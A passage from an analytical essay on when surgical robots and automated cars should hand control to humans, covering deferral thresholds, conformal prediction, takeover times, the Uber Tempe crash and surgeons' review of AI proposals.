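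This changes which threshold is better. Let *s* be the surgeon's failure rate whenever she takes over. The position threshold then scores 2 + 23*s* + 4*d*, and the combined threshold scores 1 + 29*s* + 9*d*. The combined threshold wins only if 6*s* + 5*d* is less than 1. With *s* at 10%, *d* has to be below 0.08 instead of 0.2. If the surgeon fails in more than one takeover in six, the combined threshold loses even when distraction does no harm, because its six extra calls lead to more than one failure on average, which outweighs the one extra rescue. Using the same *s* for easy and hard cases is probably too pessimistic, but setting it to zero is too optimistic.

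A field of machine learning called learning to defer puts the person's errors into the rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing it, in work from 2018. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the basic condition: asking an expert pays when the expected reduction in error exceeds the fee for asking. For the surgical robot, let *p* again be its chance of acting correctly, *E* the harm from a wrong action and *C* the burden of a call. If *q* is the surgeon's chance of success in the same case, the robot should call when

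(*q* − *p*) × *E* > *C*

If *E* is twenty times *C*, the robot should call the surgeon whenever her chance is more than five percentage points better than its own. It should call if its chance is 0.90 and the surgeon's is 0.98, but not if both are 0.60, although the simple rule, which uses only *p*, would have it call in the second case. With several experts, each can have her own error rate and her own value of *C*, so the robot might call a trainee about one problem and a consultant about another.

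Using this rule in an operating theatre raises two difficulties. It picks the robot or the surgeon, whichever is more likely to succeed, even when both will probably fail and it may be better to stop or change the plan. It also requires an estimate of *q* for cases that are hard for robots and for a surgeon who has just been interrupted. Her performance will depend on how fast she can take over, and it may change during a long shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts whose performance changes over time and cites a method that accounts for fatigue.

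Letting either the robot or the surgeon decide alone can also waste information that the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) works through an example in which the human and the machine each have access to a different feature of the case. Each is right half the time, so any rule for choosing between them is also right half the time. A predictor that combines the two features does better. This suggests that a robot should sometimes ask the surgeon a question and then continue, instead of giving her the controls.

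*A Query Is Not a Commitment* goes further and lets the machine correct the expert's answer before using it. That may well reduce errors in forecasting. In surgery, however, the robot would be consulting the surgeon without handing her the decision, and a record showing only that it had asked her would be misleading.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Thompson and colleagues' thresholds carried no guarantee about future error rates. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides one, using past cases to decide how unusual a new case must be before the machine reacts.

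Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used it for surgical tasks such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Their detector learns what the camera normally shows after a given series of movements, and scores how far the actual image differs from this. To set the alarm threshold for a task, they recorded 19 successful runs and took the highest score from any of them. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 runs' highest scores, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest and setting off a false alarm. This holds for any distribution of scores, and setting the threshold requires no examples of failure.

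With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera, it caught only 46.2% of failures. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so both detection rates are consistent with it. The average alarm came about a second after the failure began, whereas Thompson and colleagues' robot is meant to call the surgeon before it fails.

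Huang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Thompson and colleagues' signal, using three networks. It caught 32.2% of failures at the same 2.5% false alarm rate, though this was not a direct replication because the networks and tasks were different. The adapted signal caught 19 of 20 dropped needles, but it missed all 20 needle runs in which simulated blood obscured the image and all 10 runs in which the camera froze. Networks that receive the same useless image can still agree on the next action. All these tests used simulation or synthetic tissue.

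A robot can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a question. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose four next steps, add "an option not listed here" and give each a confidence score. They then used 400 scenarios with known answers to find the score that the right answer reaches in, say, 85% of cases. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that reaches this score. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should keep both options and ask which bowl to use.

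Ren and colleagues ran 50 trials in which a real robot arm sorted toy food. They aimed for 75% of tasks completed, and the robot completed 74%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of the trials. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers faithfully, and Thompson and colleagues' count has the same gap.

Later work shows that it is hard to combine few calls with a reliable guarantee. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) finds that poor confidence scores lead to overly large sets of options and too many questions. It reduces them by estimating what the person wants separately from which behaviour would achieve it. *ENCP* (2026) tests software agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. The standard method's sets were meant to include the right step 90% of the time but did so only 85.4% of the time. A corrected method reached 96.5%, but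 the average set grew from 2.6 options to 6.7, and larger sets make the agent ask more often. *INSIGHT* (2025) concludes that conformal prediction is useful mainly as a diagnostic baseline for robots that act over many steps, and gets its most reliable results from a help trigger trained on detailed labels.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold based on whether the whole task succeeds. They run a set of calibration tasks at each candidate threshold, with an expert supplying the action whenever the robot asks, and count the failures. A threshold passes if a system whose true failure rate was at the chosen limit would be unlikely to produce so few failures. They use the passing threshold with the fewest requests. In simulation, this raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points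 over the same kind of robot without requests.

This approach could fill the gap in Thompson and colleagues' objective. If real surgeons answered the calls during calibration, their failures would count along with the robot's. But calibration would then take many operations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, a team testing a single threshold in 100 runs could see at most 4 failures, and testing several thresholds at once makes the standard stricter.

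### Robots that correct themselves

A robot can also respond to trouble by trying again. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on only the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal, using eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention. One part of its software issues instructions in words, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and another turns them into movements. The training data included demonstrations in which an operator deliberately put the robot in a failed state and then showed it how to recover. In one video on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier wrongly reaches for two tubes at once and the software redirects it to one.

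Eight successes in eight cases is impressive, but the sample is small. A robot that failed in 30% of cases would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all eight.

A person can correct this robot by speaking to it. The Robot Report gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left", and the robot learns from such feedback. The surgeon can therefore add what she sees while the robot keeps working, roughly as *To Ask or Not to Ask* recommends. But she has to notice the problem herself, so she is on the loop and has to keep paying attention.

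People differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices intervened earlier, while more experienced people gave the robot time to solve the problem and stepped in closer to the point where it got stuck. Waiting does little harm in a tunnel, but it could do serious harm when the robot is holding an artery. Jiang and colleagues argue that people should be able to intervene on their own initiative and that the robot should also be able to ask for help, which seems right for surgery too.

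Some autonomous robots have already operated on live animals. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021) reports a robot that joined sections of bowel in live pigs after an operator chose among plans it had generated. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced that its system had pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal.

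Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, later removed the appendix from live rabbits with a robot that also controlled the electric current for cutting. It succeeded in three of four animals, taking 15 to 34 seconds from approach to cut. In the fourth, the transfer of control from surgeon to robot failed. The surgeon handed over control while one of the robot's arms was in an awkward position, a safety mechanism stopped the arm before the robot could act, and the surgeon finished by hand.

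The surgeon could take back control at any moment and pressed a key to tell the robot when to start each phase of the operation. Yee and colleagues had wanted software to recognise the phases, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. Her involvement was therefore fixed in advance rather than triggered by the robot's uncertainty. Robots that call the surgeon when they are uncertain are still mostly confined to the laboratory, as is much of this field. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, a review by Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), all 32 studies of autonomous surgical assistants used simulation, artificial models or tissue outside the body.

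### What confidence leaves out

Suppose Thompson and colleagues' robot is removing a gallbladder and the camera shows a suspicious growth on a nearby organ. The patient has consented only to having her gallbladder removed. Removing the growth now might spare her a second operation, but it might also cause a complication she would not have accepted. If the robot has been trained to remove such growths, disagreement among its five networks may be low and may fall after the first movement, as it should. The robot would then continue without calling the surgeon.

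The more elaborate methods also don't make a confident robot call the surgeon, however grave the moral question. Learning to defer compares the robot's chance of technical success with the surgeon's, so the robot becomes less likely to call as it gets better at removing growths. Conformal prediction would leave a single option, "remove it", and the robot would act without calling.

One remedy is to detect morally salient features directly, as the eldercare designs try to do. A simpler one is to require the surgeon's approval at fixed points, such as before the robot cuts anything outside the agreed plan, however confident it is. Yee and colleagues' surgeon had such a checkpoint, a keypress, at every phase, but only because the software could not yet recognise the phases itself. Better software would make the keypress technically unnecessary, though there would still be good reason to keep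 it as a point of approval.

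## Taking control back within seconds: automated cars and the Tempe crash

Even if a robot calls the surgeon at the right moment, the surgeon has to take over before the patient is harmed. Most measurements of how quickly people can take over come from automated cars. Researchers can put ordinary drivers in a simulator, let the software drive, and record what happens when it hands back control. The fatal crash in Tempe also left a public, second-by-second record of a failure on a real road. The most obvious difference from surgery is that a car at 45 miles per hour covers 20 metres every second and can't safely stop at once, while a robot holding a piece of tissue often can.

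### Why watching a machine is hard

Before these automated cars existed, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft, that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant installed a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, she can't check each decision in real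 time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over is also difficult because it takes time to understand what a process is doing and what it will do next. An operator who controls the process by hand keeps track of this continuously. Bainbridge notes that operators may come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over at once acts on minimal information. She also needs manual skills, which fade without use, and the process is probably behaving abnormally when she needs them.

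In its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviews experiments by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues on how people monitor automation. Parasuraman's group found automation complacency in a simulated industrial task with several systems to monitor, published in 1993, and in air traffic control, in 2001. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they tend to supervise a more reliable machine less well.

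In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence and concluded that complacency arises when people have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A hospital therefore can't count on experienced surgeons to be immune to either.

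It is also unclear how much other work the person watching should have. She is prone to complacency if she has several tasks, but she runs into the half-hour limit if she only watches a quiet display.

Crash investigations have since supported the main point. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that drivers of partly automated cars can disengage from driving for extended periods. It also finds that monitoring how drivers interact with the steering wheel, the usual check on their attention, is inadequate. This kind of monitoring does not show where the driver is looking.

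### How long a takeover takes

Engineers grade automated cars on a scale from 0 to 5, similar to the scale used for surgical robots. At level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3, she may look away but must take over when the car alerts her. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe state without her help.

When there is no immediate hazard, drivers typically need 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control, according to a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton cited in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025). The time depends largely on how engaged the driver is and what else she is doing. The slow end of that range matters more for safety than the average, because a driver who needs 20 seconds won't be ready if the system allows only ten.

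The rules for automated lane keeping, a level 3 system for motorways, give the driver up to ten seconds to take back control. For the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), researchers tested 97 drivers in simulators at two universities. In each trial, the car drove itself for two to four minutes while the participant read a magazine, watched a film, played Tetris, solved a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing in particular. Then the car beeped and displayed a request to take over.

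The researchers hadn't told participants about the ten-second limit. Many took over quickly anyway, but some needed longer, and even putting the lid back on a pen could cause a delay. Phone users were often fast because they started driving while still using the phone. Eye tracking showed that participants mostly looked at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors.

A quick takeover can therefore be unsafe. Earlier studies, which the Department for Transport also reviews, put the time to regain enough situation awareness at 3 to 20 seconds. A driver who touches the controls after two seconds may need many more to gain effective control. The simulator results may be optimistic, because drivers probably regain control more easily after four minutes of automation than after an hour.

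In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues tested whether a longer warning helps drivers take back control. They gave 16 drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice as a simulated traffic jam cleared, and the car kept control until the notice ran out. Over the next minute, drivers averaged 63.9 miles per hour after the long warning and 60.7 after the short one, though most of the gap had closed by the end. Pampel and colleagues take the faster acceleration as a sign that these drivers better understood the new conditions. That is plausible, but speed is an indirect measure of awareness, because a driver who doesn't yet know what is around her is right to go slowly.

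In half of the drives, participants played Tetris on a tablet while the car was in control. They then had less trouble keeping the car steady in its lane after taking over. Without the game, they took up to 25 seconds to settle after the short warning. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept them mentally active, or that drivers without it were turning the wheel to try to switch off the automation. A study of 16 people is too small to show which explanation is right, or to justify giving a supervising surgeon a game. But the result does complicate the older theory, because a person with nothing else to do may not be the most ready to act.

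### Fifteen drivers at a surgeon's console

Levendovics and colleagues tested emergency handoffs using a da Vinci surgical console connected to a driving simulator. They fitted a steering wheel to the console's hand controls and adapted its pedals. Users must put their heads into a viewer to see the scene, and a sensor detects whether they are there. This let the researchers cut participants off completely from the road.

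Fifteen licensed drivers took part, 13 men and 2 women, mostly aged 21 to 34. While the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, each driver kept their head out of the viewer and typed a text message. Three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, an alarm sounded and the software gave up control. Each driver went through four versions. In two, the pedestrian stepped out in front of the car. In the other two, the alarm was false and the pedestrian stayed on the pavement. One of each pair had an oncoming car. The researchers told participants that unnecessary braking would carry a penalty.

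Drivers took an average of 2.82 seconds to respond in runs that ended in a collision and 2.70 seconds in runs that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. These times run from the alarm to the driver's first input, so they exclude any further time needed to gain effective control. On average, nobody was controlling the car for most of the three seconds before it reached the pedestrian.

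Participants' awareness of their surroundings seemed to matter more than how quickly they took control. After each run, they answered questions about details such as the pedestrian, the traffic and the speed limit. They scored 3.87 on average when they had avoided a collision and 2.79 when they had not, although this difference also fell short of significance (*p* = 0.078). Within the third and fourth versions separately, higher awareness was associated with fewer collisions (*p* = 0.019 and 0.033). Awareness improved slightly from run to run, but takeover time did not.

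Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation is decisive and that training drivers in this skill could make takeovers safer. The evidence is fairly weak. Neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing four versions separately. The drivers answered the questions after the outcome, so a collision may have impaired their memory of the scene, rather than poor awareness causing the collision. The study also had no comparison group that watched the road throughout.

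The false alarms are at least as relevant to surgery. Collisions increased in the second version, where the pedestrian was safe but another car was approaching, and most collisions across the experiment were with the kerb. An unnecessary call can therefore cause an accident by forcing an unprepared person to act at once. The count of calls made by Thompson and colleagues' tissue robot would show this as the surgeon failing at a task that the robot would have completed.

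A surgeon at the console should respond faster than these drivers, because she has years of training on the instruments and knows the operation she is supervising, whereas they had one minute of practice with an unusual steering wheel. But she may have to recognise damaged anatomy in a bleeding field, which is harder to take in than a pedestrian on a clear road. The experiment is weak evidence of how many seconds she would need, but it shows that three seconds' warning leaves little time for anything beyond the first movement.

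### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel with instructions to monitor the road and intervene in an emergency, which put her on the loop. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced her.

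| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Travels at about 44 miles per hour | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object and vehicle, then to bicycle; no predicted path crosses the car's | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Software finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
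| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds as a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Its designers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

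Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software used that second to check the hazard while the operator was supposed to step in. The car sounded an alert only if a collision was still coming after that second and the permitted level of braking could not prevent it. It then slowed gradually, and would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

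Vasquez had 0.2 seconds between that alert and the impact. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the car signaled that it was disengaging. That was only slightly slower than the average driver in Budapest, but she would have needed the alert much sooner to take control before the impact.

By the NTSB's figures, full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car short of Herzberg. If the car had alerted the operator at that first detection, an operator who reacted in three seconds would have had half a second to spare. But a car that sent an alert for every object it could not yet classify would send them constantly. If it had waited until the third change of classification, which is a reasonable sign that something is wrong, the alert would have come about 3.8 seconds before impact and left only 1.7 seconds to start braking. No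 sensible deferral rule would have been enough here unless the car also began to slow down by itself.

### What Uber had taken away

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

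Uber had removed a human safeguard too. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber then had the driver record them on a tablet, partly so that it could run more cars. The NTSB points out that the second employee could have noticed a hazard and would have reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

Uber also had a way to detect operators who were not watching the road. A camera filmed Vasquez throughout, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks caught 18 operators using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the others.

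On the night of the crash, Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 15 minutes into the trip, well before Bainbridge's half-hour limit. That limit applies to motivated people with nothing to distract them, but a video service was streaming a television show to Vasquez's account throughout the trip.

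The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also called prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Starting a television show is also a choice, and people may judge responsibility differently depending on which description they use.

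After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and dropped the one-second suppression. It also installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB had identified most of these safeguards as missing in Tempe, and none of the changes relies on the operator trying harder.

### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her without a second employee.

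The case seems to fit the idea of the moral crumple zone, which Elish introduced in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) to describe people who take the blame despite having had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the comparison quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

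The objection is that an operator has real duties and can neglect them. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The NTSB's analysis gives this considerable support. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, so Vasquez had real control. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but the prosecution's argument required only that she watch the road.

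Vasquez is therefore an awkward example of the moral crumple zone. It seems fair to hold her responsible for watching a show, if that is what she did, or for reading messages, but not for failing to act within 0.2 seconds of the alert or for a lapse of attention that almost anyone would eventually have in that seat. Her guilt does not reduce Uber's. Uber put one person in each car, had already caught 18 operators on their phones and rarely checked the rest, so it could expect that one of them would be looking down when the software failed. Elish's idea best fits the outcome, in which only the operator was held criminally responsible.

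A useful test for a hospital is whether a conscientious surgeon, in the same position and with the same information, would probably have prevented the harm. If so, the supervising surgeon's own conduct matters. But naming a supervisor only decides in advance whom to blame if even a conscientious surgeon would probably have failed, because the call came too late or because she had been watching an uneventful screen for two hours.

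### Whether the robot can wait

Bainbridge argues that the choice of response depends on how fast the failure happens. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can be left alone for several minutes while operators work out what is wrong, they can shut it down by hand. Failures within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the process.

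For a surgical robot, the equivalent of shutting down is a safe holding state, one that the robot can maintain without harming the patient until somebody has effective control. Let *W* be the time from the call to the point at which harm would begin if the robot carried on, *H* the extra time it gains by holding, and *T* the takeover time. The handoff can work only if

*W* + *H* > *T*

The Tempe car had a *W* of 0.2 seconds and gained almost nothing by slowing gradually. In the Budapest experiment, *W* was three seconds and *H* was zero, because the software released the controls at the alarm. The Finnish medicine dispenser can usually wait for hours once it has locked away a sachet. *T* should be the time a slow takeover takes, not an average one. If surgeons' takeover times varied as much as those of drivers in calm conditions, a robot would have to hold for at least 26 seconds to cover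 the slowest surgeons.

Whether a surgical robot can safely keep still while it waits for a clinician depends on the task and the moment. A robot that is pulling tissue aside can often do so, though not indefinitely, since prolonged tension can damage the tissue. One that has clamped an artery can wait safely for as long as the organ the artery supplies can go without blood. If the robot has just cut a vessel by accident, keeping still is not safe, because the patient goes on bleeding. It would need to respond automatically, such as by applying pressure, before a clinician could help. Breathing and heartbeat also move organs, so an instrument that stays fixed in space may still move relative to the organ it is touching.

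A safety mechanism stopped Yee and colleagues' robot during the failed transfer of control in a rabbit, and keeping still was safe because the robot had not yet begun to act. Huang and colleagues' detector typically raised its alarm only after a failure had begun. In that case, *W* may already be below zero, and safety depends on what the robot can hold.

A holding state would also let the surgeon answer a call without immediately accepting control. She could put her head in the viewer, see what the robot was doing and why it had stopped, and take the instruments only when she was ready. The console's head sensor could block the transfer until she was in place, although it can't detect whether she understands what she sees. Pampel and colleagues cite a study in which drivers steered better after transitions they had timed themselves, which gives some support to letting the person set the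 pace. An unnecessary call would also do less harm, because she could look, find nothing wrong and let the robot continue, instead of making a sudden movement as the drivers did.

Designers would have to establish *H* for each step of an operation before letting the robot perform it alone, and measure *T* with surgeons who had really been doing something else. For some steps, *H* will be shorter than any realistic takeover time, and no automatic response will be good enough. For those steps, the surgeon should have her hands on the controls from the start.

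## Surgeons checking a robot's alignment and an AI's incision line

A surgeon who approves a robot's plan before the robot moves is in the loop, and she can study the plan for as long as she needs instead of having to take over within seconds. That time helps only if she can tell a good plan from a bad one. One group of researchers tested this by asking people whether a robot had located a patient's bones correctly, and another by asking surgeons whether software had drawn an incision line in the right place.

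### How a wrong map misplaces an implant

An orthopaedic robot usually follows a plan based on a three-dimensional scan. The patient never lies on the operating table exactly as she lay in the scanner, so the robot has to convert every point on the scan into a point in the operating theatre. Engineers call this alignment "registration". For a rigid bone, it consists of six numbers, three for position and three for rotation.

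One common method uses X-rays taken during the operation. Software estimates the six numbers, computes the X-ray image that the scan would produce from that position, and adjusts the estimate until the computed image matches the real one. This is called 2D/3D registration because it aligns a two-dimensional X-ray with a three-dimensional scan.

If the registration places the bone 3 mm from its true position, a robot that follows its plan perfectly drills 3 mm from where the surgeon intended. The displacement caused by a rotation error grows with distance from the centre of rotation, and an error of 2 degrees moves a point 5 cm away by about 1.7 mm. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) note in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that human surgeons recognise subtle misalignments and compensate for them, while current robots typically execute the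 plan without independently checking the registration.

Checking the match on a screen is hard because an X-ray shows no depth. If a bone is 70 cm from the X-ray source, moving it 5 mm closer changes its size in the image by less than 1%. Vertebrae also look alike. According to *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration*, nearly half of spinal neurosurgeons report having operated on the wrong vertebra at least once.

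Software can't yet do the checking by itself. Cho and colleagues' review cites an automated method from 2015 that failed in over 6% of cases, even in the application it was built for. There is also no agreed standard to test software against. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, points out that current regulation has no standardised measures of registration performance.

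### The Johns Hopkins experiments

Sue Min Cho, Mathias Unberath and their colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have spent several years studying how well people do this check. Their first experiment, reported in *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (Cho, Grupp and colleagues, 2023), compared a neutral display with one that guided the viewer's attention and one that suggested which features should line up. The display affected people's judgements, but the best accuracy was only about 65%. The 2026 review concludes that people distinguished larger errors from smaller ones better than chance but not well enough for reliable verification, and that a later study of the pelvis had similar findings.

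The next idea was to have a neural network help the checker. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, trained a network to accept or reject registrations, using real and simulated X-rays of five cadaver pelvises. A registration counted as acceptable if its average error was below 2 mm. Five people, all with engineering backgrounds, then judged 12 registrations in each of three conditions: alone, with the network's decision, and with its decision plus an explanation. The explanation included a heat map of the image regions that influenced the network and an indication of whether the network was certain.

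The researchers chose cases so that the network was wrong on half of them. They then weighted the results by how often each kind of right or wrong verdict occurred in the full test set.

| Who or what decides | Share of correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 55% |
| People with the network's verdict | 71% |
| People with the verdict and an explanation | 68% |
| The network alone | 76% |
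| A rule that rejects every registration | 72% |

The last row is calculated from the test set, in which about 72% of registrations were unacceptable. A rule that rejects everything matches or beats all three human conditions, even though it would be useless in a hospital because no operation could go ahead. The network scored 76%, but by the same figures, about 45% of the registrations it accepted were unacceptable.

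Participants did well when the network was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. Explanations helped modestly with some of its errors and raised participants' trust in the network, but overall accuracy was slightly lower with explanations (68%) than without them (71%). With five participants, that difference means little. Cho and colleagues chose engineers because people from industry might do this kind of checking in future, but engineers may not judge as surgeons would.

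### Nineteen surgeons and 71 wrong overlays

Morais and colleagues tested surgeons on suggested incision lines in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. STITCHES's newsletter summary, *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), gives the main results. Nineteen surgeons viewed 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut. A cut in the wrong place in this operation can injure the bile duct. The overlays came from a mock AI, so the researchers could decide which ones would be wrong.

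The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right. These percentages are consistent with 123 acceptances out of 160 correct overlays, so about three in ten overlays were wrong. Accepting every overlay would have been right 69% of the time, so the surgeons' review slightly reduced accuracy.

That comparison is a little unfair to the surgeons, because accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a good line, which wastes some time, and accepting a bad one, which may injure the patient. Judging a reviewer therefore requires measuring both how well she tells wrong proposals from right ones and how readily she accepts proposals in general.

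### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Suppose each overlay gives the surgeon an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong overlays look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, and she rejects an overlay when the impression passes some threshold. The measure *d′* is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and right overlays, in standard deviations:

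*d′* = *z*(share of wrong overlays rejected) − *z*(share of right overlays rejected)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The surgeons rejected 39.4% of wrong overlays and 23.1% of right ones, so *d′* is −0.27 − (−0.74), or about 0.47. A surgeon with this *d′* who had to pick the wrong overlay from a pair of one right and one wrong would succeed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The estimate is imprecise. Even if every decision were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.8.

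The surgeons' threshold was also a problem, because they leaned towards accepting. Cardiac surgeons may lean the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex cases, then could revise their ratings after seeing expert answers. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way.

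Suppose a hospital's software makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. The first row of this table applies the rates from Morais and colleagues' experiment. The other two rows assume a stricter surgeon with the same *d′*.

| Surgeon's threshold | Errors stopped | Errors passed | Good proposals rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the experiment | 20 | 30 | 219 |
| Leaning neither way | 30 | 20 | 387 |
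| Strict enough to stop 90% of errors | 45 | 5 | 753 |

At the experiment's rates, 5% of proposals are wrong before review, compared with 4% of those the surgeon accepts, and only about one in 12 of her rejections is justified. Telling her to be more careful could move her to a lower row of the table, but in the last row she rejects so many good proposals that the software is hardly worth having.

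Whether such a review is worthwhile depends on *k*, how many times worse it is to pass an error than to reject a good proposal. Measured in needless rejections, the total harm is 30*k* + 219 if the surgeons review the proposals, 50*k* if they accept them all, and 950 if they reject them all. Review does the least harm only if *k* is between about 11 and 24. If *k* is lower, the hospital might as well let the software decide, and if it is higher, the surgeon should ignore the overlay and choose the line herself. An injured bile duct is surely more than 24 times as bad as a needless rejection, so on these figures the surgeon shouldn't use the overlay at all.

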